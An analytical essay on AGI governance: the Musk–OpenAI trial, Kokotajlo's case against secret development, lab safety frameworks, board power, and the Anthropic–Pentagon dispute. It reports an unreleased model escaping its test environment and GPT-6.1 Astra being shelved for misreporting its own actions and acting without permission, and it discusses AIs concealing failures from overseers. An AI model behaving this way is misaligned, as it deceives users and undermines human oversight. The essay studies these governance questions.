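The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had abandoned the nonprofit mission and enriched themselves. Musk wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, the court to undo the for-profit structure, and Altman and Brockman to lose their positions, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

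Altman told the jury that Musk's demand for total control had made him extremely uncomfortable. The founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Altman said Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the shares and had always wanted a majority. He recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if Musk died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

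OpenAI had told the same story about the children in a blog post that January, but the 2017 letter doesn't mention it, though it would have greatly strengthened the argument there. Brockman and Sutskever may have had reasons to leave it out. Still, the story is weaker evidence than the letter, which they wrote to Musk at the time and which he could have disputed.

Musk gave a different account of who threatened to take control. He testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million, his time and his reputation because everyone had agreed that it would be a charity. He did not object to a for-profit arm that served the nonprofit. He said the betrayal came in 2023, when a large new deal with Microsoft made him fear that Microsoft would own AGI that a charity had developed. When his own lawyer asked why he hadn't sued in 2018, he answered that thinking someone might steal your car isn't the same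 as someone stealing it.

Each side thus accused the other of causing the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent, and each could point to the other's self-interest. Musk's lawyers read from a 2017 entry in Brockman's private journal, in which he noted that one outcome would take him to $1 billion. Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit if he believed that AGI belonged in an open-source nonprofit. Musk agreed under questioning that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk.

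According to KTVU, the defence also said that OpenAI had stopped describing itself as open source because openness would speed up competitors' progress. Sutskever's concern in 2016 was different. He worried that openness would help someone unscrupulous build an AI that underwent a hard takeoff. A careful lab might worry about both, but any company that sells a product has a reason to keep its methods from competitors, whatever it believes about the dangers of AI.

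On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), and the limit was three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a substantial amount of evidence supported its finding, accepted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

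Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure. The jury also did not decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whose account of the founders' motives is right. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

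Both sides also quoted private writings selectively. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him, from notes of a call, as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of those notes, in which Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that would still be essentially philanthropic. OpenAI also left material out of its March 2024 post, which argued that Musk had known the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. The main text quoted Sutskever's conclusion that the lab should become less open, but omitted his reasoning about a hard takeoff and stopped just before his remark about recruitment.

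Some of the long extracts that OpenAI published make it look bad. In November 2017 Brockman wrote of Musk in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says this referred to deceiving Musk by accepting his terms and then changing the structure anyway, which it says never happened. Passages that hurt the side that published them deserve more trust than the surrounding commentary.

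### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

OpenAI's founders argued over who should control AGI. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that even a well-meaning small group becomes dangerous if it works in secret. He thought there was a good chance that a company would train AGI before 2030, meaning an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that labs already had frontier capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, while using the system to automate their own research and build stronger ones.

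They would have reason to keep the project secret, since an announcement might bring a public backlash, make competitors race harder, or prompt someone to shut the project down. Kokotajlo compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Automation would make secrecy easier, since the work would need fewer people.

He expected the lab's leaders to tell the White House about the project, even if they had bad intentions. A president who learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew and approved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Founder control would then merge with state control, and a few company leaders and officials would make the decisions together.

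The first danger Kokotajlo saw in secret development was that the group would lose control of the AI. Only a few dozen people would check whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some failures are easy to find and fix, but in others the AI tries to stop people from noticing that anything is wrong. With a very capable system, one failure of this second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was an AI that its makers wrongly believed to be aligned. He put rough odds on the possibilities, but they add up to only 95% and their labels don't match his own list, so it's hard to conclude much from them.

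The second danger would remain even if the AI worked exactly as its makers wished. They could use it to take over the US government, or they could start with something smaller. For example, if they feared being tried for reckless decisions they had made, they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial and end up keeping power they had meant to give away. This resembles what Brockman and Sutskever told Musk, that good intentions at the start are no guarantee once someone has control.

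### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo once thought openness in AGI development was bad for humanity because he expected it to cause an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. By 2025 he thought that much of this race was happening anyway, and that announcing a milestone would change little if rivals were already going nearly as fast as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knew, and pointed out that the Soviet Union learned the Manhattan Project's secrets even though Congress did not.

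He had also stopped believing that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now thought that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power in the chaos that followed. His new estimates of what a small group would do with AGI and how rivals would respond to disclosure probably contributed more to this change than his forecast of who would control AGI under secrecy.

He also decided that he had thought about openness too simply, as a single scale from total secrecy to public weights and code. His new proposal was mostly disclosure, and would still keep the weights from terrorists. The public would know what the latest systems could do, and scientists could study them and criticise the developer's *safety case*, its argument that the system isn't endangering people.

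He wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and companies and governments to adopt reporting rules that would make a breach hard to hide. For instance, once a lab's models reached a set score, it would have to publish its best internal results. It would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model it was still using internally, and let employees criticise the safety case online without permission.

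Kokotajlo hoped this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety research. He conceded that the same few people would still make the decisions. He was also more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular remedy.

### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

The most serious objection, from a reader's comment on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, was that publication could tell competitors a great deal they didn't know. American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published internal results would point competitors towards the research that works and help them raise money. Access to the model could let them train their own systems on its answers.

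Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can doesn't fully answer the objection that disclosure would make their efforts more productive. A lab already working as hard as it can on three approaches will still move faster if it learns that two of them won't work.

Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but that a rule for every company should be judged by its effect on the whole field. That effect depends on whether a leading lab would use a longer lead for safety, and whether that would help more than outsiders could. The commenter also thought that people in the industry and their investors basically knew what was happening already, but that the public didn't and could dismiss reports of rapid progress as hype unless they came from a credible source.

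The objector found this fairly persuasive but replied that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones. If the labs with the best security also tend to spend the most on safety, compulsory disclosure would take the most information from the labs we would most want to be ahead. Nobody in the exchange had measurements of how much a published test score or a few months of monitored access speeds up a competitor, and the case for disclosing results is much stronger if that effect is small. A rule could also require a lab to publish its safety case and scores without requiring it to give thousands of people access to the model.

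Another reader doubted that disclosure would change who holds power. This reader argued that power will belong to whoever chooses the AI's goals, which will be the lab's leaders unless the president takes over, and that no existing method of voting or consultation could give all of humanity a real say. This seems too pessimistic about partial checks, since courts, legislators and employees can obstruct a project they know about without having a perfect way to run it. But the objection does show that publishing a safety case, as Kokotajlo proposes, limits a small group only if somebody outside it has the power to act on what they read.

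One commenter accepted nearly all of Kokotajlo's forecast but drew the opposite lesson about the White House. The commenter hoped that if a lab such as Sutskever's new company was about to win, it would hide the last week or two of work from the president and make the AGI serve humanity first. The commenter trusted a scientist like Sutskever more than the government, and so wanted fewer people to see what the small group was doing, whereas Kokotajlo wanted more.

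## Control by company rules: boards, safety frameworks and outside audits

In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk might end up controlling AGI, so they asked him for a different company structure. Their request makes sense only if they believed that company rules can restrain whoever runs a lab.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated its mission and promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. Someone must be able to enforce such promises, so labs have given power to independent directors or, at Anthropic, to a trust whose members hold no shares and choose some of the directors. Auditors check whether a company has followed its safety framework.

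People who hold this belief have reason to prefer closed weights, since a lab can enforce its rules only on a model it keeps on its own computers. Closed weights also let the lab widen access in stages, from its own staff to selected testers to the public, and narrow it again if something goes wrong. They also have reason to favour disclosure, because an auditor who never sees the test results can't judge whether the lab obeyed its rules.

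### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet its duties under Californian and European law. The framework follows the usual procedure. It first defines severe harm, which includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It then describes tiers of capability for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the AI. The cyber tiers range from models that give attackers little beyond public information and known methods to models that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them.

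Before releasing a model, staff run automated tests that measure its danger only indirectly. A low score can show that the model hasn't reached the next tier. Because a high score doesn't prove that it has, staff also consult experts, ask people to attack the model's safeguards, and use more expensive outside tests. OpenAI calls the final determination "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

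The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees, then recommends what to do about the remaining risk. Under the 2025 version of the company's older Preparedness Framework, senior management could accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversaw the result. If the risk is too high, OpenAI has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

OpenAI faced a threshold of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* called the evidence preliminary. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety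 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The added monitoring suggests that OpenAI was tightening its rules, but a company that can tighten its own rules after a worrying test can also loosen them. Outsiders had trouble establishing even who applied the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insisted that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

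On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult work without help.

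The written procedure relies on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short because of how it tended to behave. None of the published tiers specifies how often a model may mislead its users before OpenAI must withhold it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but that bar was a matter of internal judgement.

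Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had planned a release and dropped it, and they could compare its stated reasons with its published framework, but they could not run the model or repeat the tests it failed. Jain explained the decision, but the public could not see whether her team, the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the board made the final decision. Outsiders also could not judge how much OpenAI gave up by dropping the release. OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable anyway, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) noted in *AI #195*.

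The shelving is still decent evidence for company governance, because OpenAI gave up a flagship release within weeks of its launch and admitted that the model was deceptive. But the public sees which models a lab stops and never learns how narrowly the others passed. A cancelled release also doesn't show whether the company still uses the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and outsiders have the least opportunity to check those for research and internal use.

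### What experts wanted in 2023, and what the law now requires

Most such practices were voluntary when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, surveyed experts in the spring of 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AGI labs, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and 51 (55.4%) replied. The team chose invitees for their expertise and availability, so the results don't represent AI researchers in general. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

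Respondents agreed with nearly all the practices. The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents supported each practice. Support reached 98% for seven practices, including assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, and having third parties audit models. The lowest average ratings were for notifying other labs (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting labs scrutinise one another (0.7). Notifying affected people and notifying a government before deployment both averaged 0.9.

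This pattern fits company governance fairly well. The practices respondents favoured most mostly let a lab decide how to act on what it learns, while most of the least popular ones would involve rivals, governments or the public. Even the least popular practices had positive average ratings, though, and respondents could agree with every statement without having to say which practices a lab should keep if its competitors dropped them.

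Lab staff rated the practices higher on average (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16), even though the practices would constrain the labs. They may have been sincere, or they may have been endorsing what their employers already did, since Schuett and colleagues drew some of the statements from the labs' existing practices. The difference is also less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the test pooled the ratings as if they were independent, although each person supplied dozens of them. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups on individual practices.

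Some of these practices are now legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

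Third-party model audits had 98% support in 2023, but of these three states only Illinois will require independent audits of any kind. The laws also let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. OpenAI, for example, wrote the framework it publishes under California's law, including the tiers and tests. Unlike in 2023, a state can now hold a company to its own published rules, but the company still has a lot of say in how strict those rules are.

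### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had more formal power than the directors of almost any other company. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors, and the independent directors held no shares. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, who resigned the same day.

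Altman had his job back within five days. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and had rights to use OpenAI's technology, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it, though he had voted for the dismissal. In the settlement, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

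People who doubt company governance conclude that formal powers fail once enough money is at stake. OpenAI's directors controlled a legal entity, but its value depended on staff and computing power that could go elsewhere, and a better-written charter would not have changed that. It would not have changed employees' incentives either. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so a prolonged crisis would have cost them a great deal.

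Defenders of company governance reply that OpenAI's old board was badly designed and acted clumsily. It was small, gave staff almost no explanation, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but too hastily, without warning key stakeholders or making a full inquiry. It also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI published only a summary, but if that finding is right, the episode didn't test whether staff would have resisted a board that showed them evidence of a dangerous model.

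The two readings overlap, because a designer could have anticipated some of the pressure. OpenAI might have negotiated terms with Microsoft that made a mass departure harder, or appointed directors the staff knew and trusted. But if a board can use its powers only when the staff and the largest investor agree, it can't reliably stop something they both want. The later trial in *Musk v. Altman* was decided on a time limit and didn't settle how far the nonprofit's mission binds the company.

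The staff's power in 2023 also counts against Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 prediction that threats to resign would lose their force as AGI approached. Such threats decided who was in charge in 2023, although the staff used them to protect the chief executive from the board. The prediction may still come true if AI takes over more of the labs' research, and whoever holds formal control will then have less to fear from the staff.

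The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that the doubters are wrong, because OpenAI's head of safety systems defended the decision and no public fight with management followed. Holding back one model is also far less disruptive than removing a chief executive. A better test would be a board blocking a release for months against management's wishes, which didn't happen in either episode.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

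Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed leaving AGI development to companies but opening their ownership to investors worldwide. Individuals, funds and governments could buy shares, including governments that compete with the United States, perhaps with a cap of 20% per country. The company would strengthen its board, for instance with more frequent meetings and its own means of internal oversight. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits. Bostrom thought the present arrangement was already fairly close to this model, which he offered tentatively as one option to compare with others.

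Bostrom's main reason was that people have relied on property law for a long time, while any new body for AGI would be untried. The United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, then cut it off with the McMahon Act of 1946. Foreign shareholders, by contrast, can sue in American courts for compensation if the government takes their property. He also hoped that countries with shares in the leading company would feel less need to race against it.

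He argued that wide shareholding would be fairer to the world than an American government project. He put global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of humanity.

These figures measure ownership, which can differ greatly from control. In Bostrom's illustrative company, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. A founder who held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, would cast 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but under his model founders could still control a company with shareholders all over the world.

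When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers objected mainly to the power and wealth its model would leave with insiders. One had declined to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion to avoid contributing to the risk of human extinction. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The reader thought the paper's model would legitimise an enormous windfall for people who had made the world more dangerous. Another pointed out that whoever directs a company can use it for personal ends at the expense of the other shareholders.

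Bostrom replied that society should hesitate to confiscate gains from people who had followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. He added that officials and university heads also abuse their positions, so critics would need a reason to think companies are worse. In his model, both the company and the host government can say no, while a state-run project has only one such check.

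The second veto is valuable only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they have a reason to oppose a government seizure, but owning shares would also give them a reason to oppose a long pause for safety. A financial stake in OpenAI was one reason employees turned against its board in November 2023, and the model would give such a stake to the people who are supposed to oversee the company. Bostrom also concedes that if AI improves very fast, regulators won't keep up, and much will depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions.

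### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis's plan of July 2026 would move part of the decision outside the company. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AI developers are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race that leaves too little time to reduce the risks. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

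Labs would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, these models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market, whether their weights were open or closed and regardless of their country of origin. Less capable models would be exempt. The body would start with tests developed in consultation with the labs. It would later write its own and keep them secret from the labs so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs, which no single company's framework can do.

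The body would get most of its money from the companies it judged. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compared this to credit ratings, where the firms that issue bonds pay the agencies that grade them. That arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the public members' interests can shift over time.

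Hassabis supported industry funding because the body would need to pay for first-rate specialists and a great deal of computing power. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed that the labs fund shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

The comparison with credit ratings also weakens if one body tests every model, because a lab couldn't switch to a more lenient tester the way a bond issuer could switch rating agencies. This holds only once the tests are compulsory, since until then a lab that dislikes its results can stop submitting models. Outside testers already work under similar limits. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that companies grant them access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

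OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments to the federal government (Reuters reported the deadline in December 2026). Companies can withdraw from either commitment, so if an auditor finds a serious problem, fixing it will depend on the lab's willingness to act.

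## Control by the state: partnership, military use and fear of takeover

A government can force a company to fix the problems an auditor finds, or shut the company down. People who expect the state to control AI, or want it to, therefore care more about how a lab and the government deal with each other than about the lab's own rules. But they favor different safety measures because they hold different beliefs about the state.

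Some researchers think the state is the only legitimate controller of powerful AI, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. They tend to support government partnerships with labs, compulsory testing, and a licence requirement for training or selling the most capable models. Someone can believe the state should control AI and still expect companies to end up controlling it.

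Others predict that the state will take over the labs, whether or not the labs agree, once AI matters enough to national power. Those who would accept a takeover have a reason to bargain early, while the labs still have something to offer, and to secure model weights so that foreign spies don't get them first. Those who fear a takeover have a reason to resist, for instance by refusing military work or by publishing code, which Bostrom thought would make nationalisation harder.

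People who fear regulatory capture expect nearly the opposite problem, a state too dependent on the labs to restrain them. They distrust any partnership that the companies design, even if they would welcome strict rules from a legislature.

### AI professionals and the Pentagon in 2020

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI professionals about working with the Department of Defense. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the survey in the spring of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six US metropolitan areas, and only 160 (4%) replied. The respondents resembled the wider group in location and employer size, but the people who didn't reply may have had different opinions of the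 military.

About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with defence funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and under a quarter felt negative. Their willingness depended heavily on the project. In an experiment, each respondent read about one of five contracts that their employer might bid for. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. When the same work involved allied countries, 81% were willing. Only 42% were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets that would make US soldiers more effective in battle.

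Between 19 and 27 people read each description, so the 42% figure represents eight people. Still, the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. The battlefield contract was fairly mild, since it didn't involve weapons that choose their own targets. Few respondents said they would resign or protest publicly over a contract. Those who objected more often said they would avoid the project or raise concerns with a superior.

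People whose employers had done defence work were more positive about it, especially if they had worked on it themselves. Experience may have reassured them, or people who objected may have avoided such employers. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because some respondents said concerns about the department had affected where they chose to work.

More than three-quarters of the 75 people who answered a question about trust said they trusted their own employer, and academia, at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest. Only a minority trusted US technology companies in general, the US government or the US military that much. Many respondents therefore trusted their own company more than the industry as a whole.

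Yet nearly all of the 62 people who answered another question said national governments should be responsible for limiting AI's harmful consequences, and they tended to rank governments above companies. Someone can therefore want the state to regulate AI without trusting it to build AI. That combination favours testing and licensing over a government laboratory. These opinions come from a small group in 2020, before today's models existed.

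### Google and Project Maven

The survey followed a staff revolt at Google, which Aiken and colleagues also describe. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that could detect and classify objects in images, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract or support the use of AI in weapons.

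The letter's slogan ruled out almost any military contract, although individual signatories may have been less absolute. The staff asked only for Google to stay out. Even if Google had fully agreed, the Pentagon could have hired another supplier to build the system.

Protest didn't always succeed in those years. Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing project. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company should support the people who defend the country, and that taking part would let it join the debate about responsible use. The Pentagon awarded Microsoft the contract in October 2019.

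### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic took a position closer to Microsoft's, with two exceptions. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

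In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept it. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in military systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to cut ties with the company. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in San Francisco blocked that wider ban in late March, so Anthropic could keep working with agencies outside the Pentagon.

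The Pentagon's supporters relied on the belief that only the state can legitimately decide how the military uses AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He said the people most accountable to voters should set the terms of war. This is a serious argument, because if a lab can choose which lawful operations its models support, its unelected founders gain a say in foreign policy.

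That argument is less persuasive if the government can easily change what is lawful. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, and that the president told the department to rewrite it in a June 2026 memorandum. They also quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

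Surveillance is a related problem. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), told the appeals court how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect, and warned of the dangers of using AI on it. Officials can lawfully hold a great deal of personal data, and people have been protected partly because no agency had enough staff to read it all.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As Hegseth's deadline arrived, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter backing Anthropic's limits. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a court brief that employees of both companies had signed in support of Anthropic. The Pentagon was then negotiating with their employers, and the letter's signatories accused the government of "trying to divide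 each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*).

The Maven protesters asked one company to leave military work. The 2026 signatories asked two companies to keep the same limits as a competitor that already sold to the military. They objected to domestic mass surveillance and to killing without human oversight, so a person could sign while approving of military intelligence analysis, logistics or cyber defence. This fits the CSET survey, in which responses depended heavily on the type of project. The number of protesters is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers reject partnership with the state.

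The later protesters asked for less than the earlier ones and still achieved less. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the letter appeared. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left because of the controversy. ICT Business reported in *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* that more than 560 Google employees, including senior researchers at DeepMind, asked Pichai in April to refuse all classified military work. Google went ahead with its deal anyway.

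Fortune (2026) reported one possible explanation in May, that AI is reducing headcounts across the industry and employees find it harder to push back. This would fit Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 prediction about threats to resign. But the government had also changed its behaviour. When Google left Maven, it gave up one contract, whereas in 2026 Google's managers had just watched the Pentagon cancel a rival's contracts and label it a supply chain risk for refusing. With only two main cases to compare, it's hard to say which mattered more.

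The April letter also went further than the February one for a practical reason. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google's employees wouldn't know if the military used their model for surveillance or autonomous killing, and a contract forbidding those uses would do little to prevent them. Someone who had accepted partnership with two exceptions could therefore conclude that the only way to enforce the exceptions was to refuse classified work altogether.

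### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had committed "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin found that Anthropic could not access its models once they were deployed in the military's own systems. After that finding, the government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

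The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, by two votes to one, on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A contract alone couldn't reassure either the Google employees, who feared that the military would secretly break its promises, or the military, which feared that a supplier would secretly build its own limits into the model.

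On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

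### Nationalisation and public shareholdings

In March 2026 the Anthropic dispute made some people in the industry expect a takeover. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would see its technology nationalised if it took white-collar jobs and also turned its back on the military. Altman said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, though this didn't seem very likely on the current path. Wilkins quoted both men in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, along with the podcast hosts Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Roose worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. Newton suggested that an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon might relieve the pressure, which is the argument for bargaining early.

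Later events only modestly support the prediction of a takeover. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and bought from other labs. A government that can choose between several suppliers doesn't need to own one, and it can already exert strong control by threatening to stop buying. A takeover would be more likely if one lab moved far ahead of the others and the state had no alternative supplier.

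The most developed recent proposal for nationalisation is *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026). They argue that both labs were founded to protect the public from corporate AI but gave in to the same incentives as other corporations. If investors abandon the two companies, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to turn their research into national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities. Public owners could make the models more transparent, refuse advertising, and save the money and energy that rival labs spend on duplicate training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

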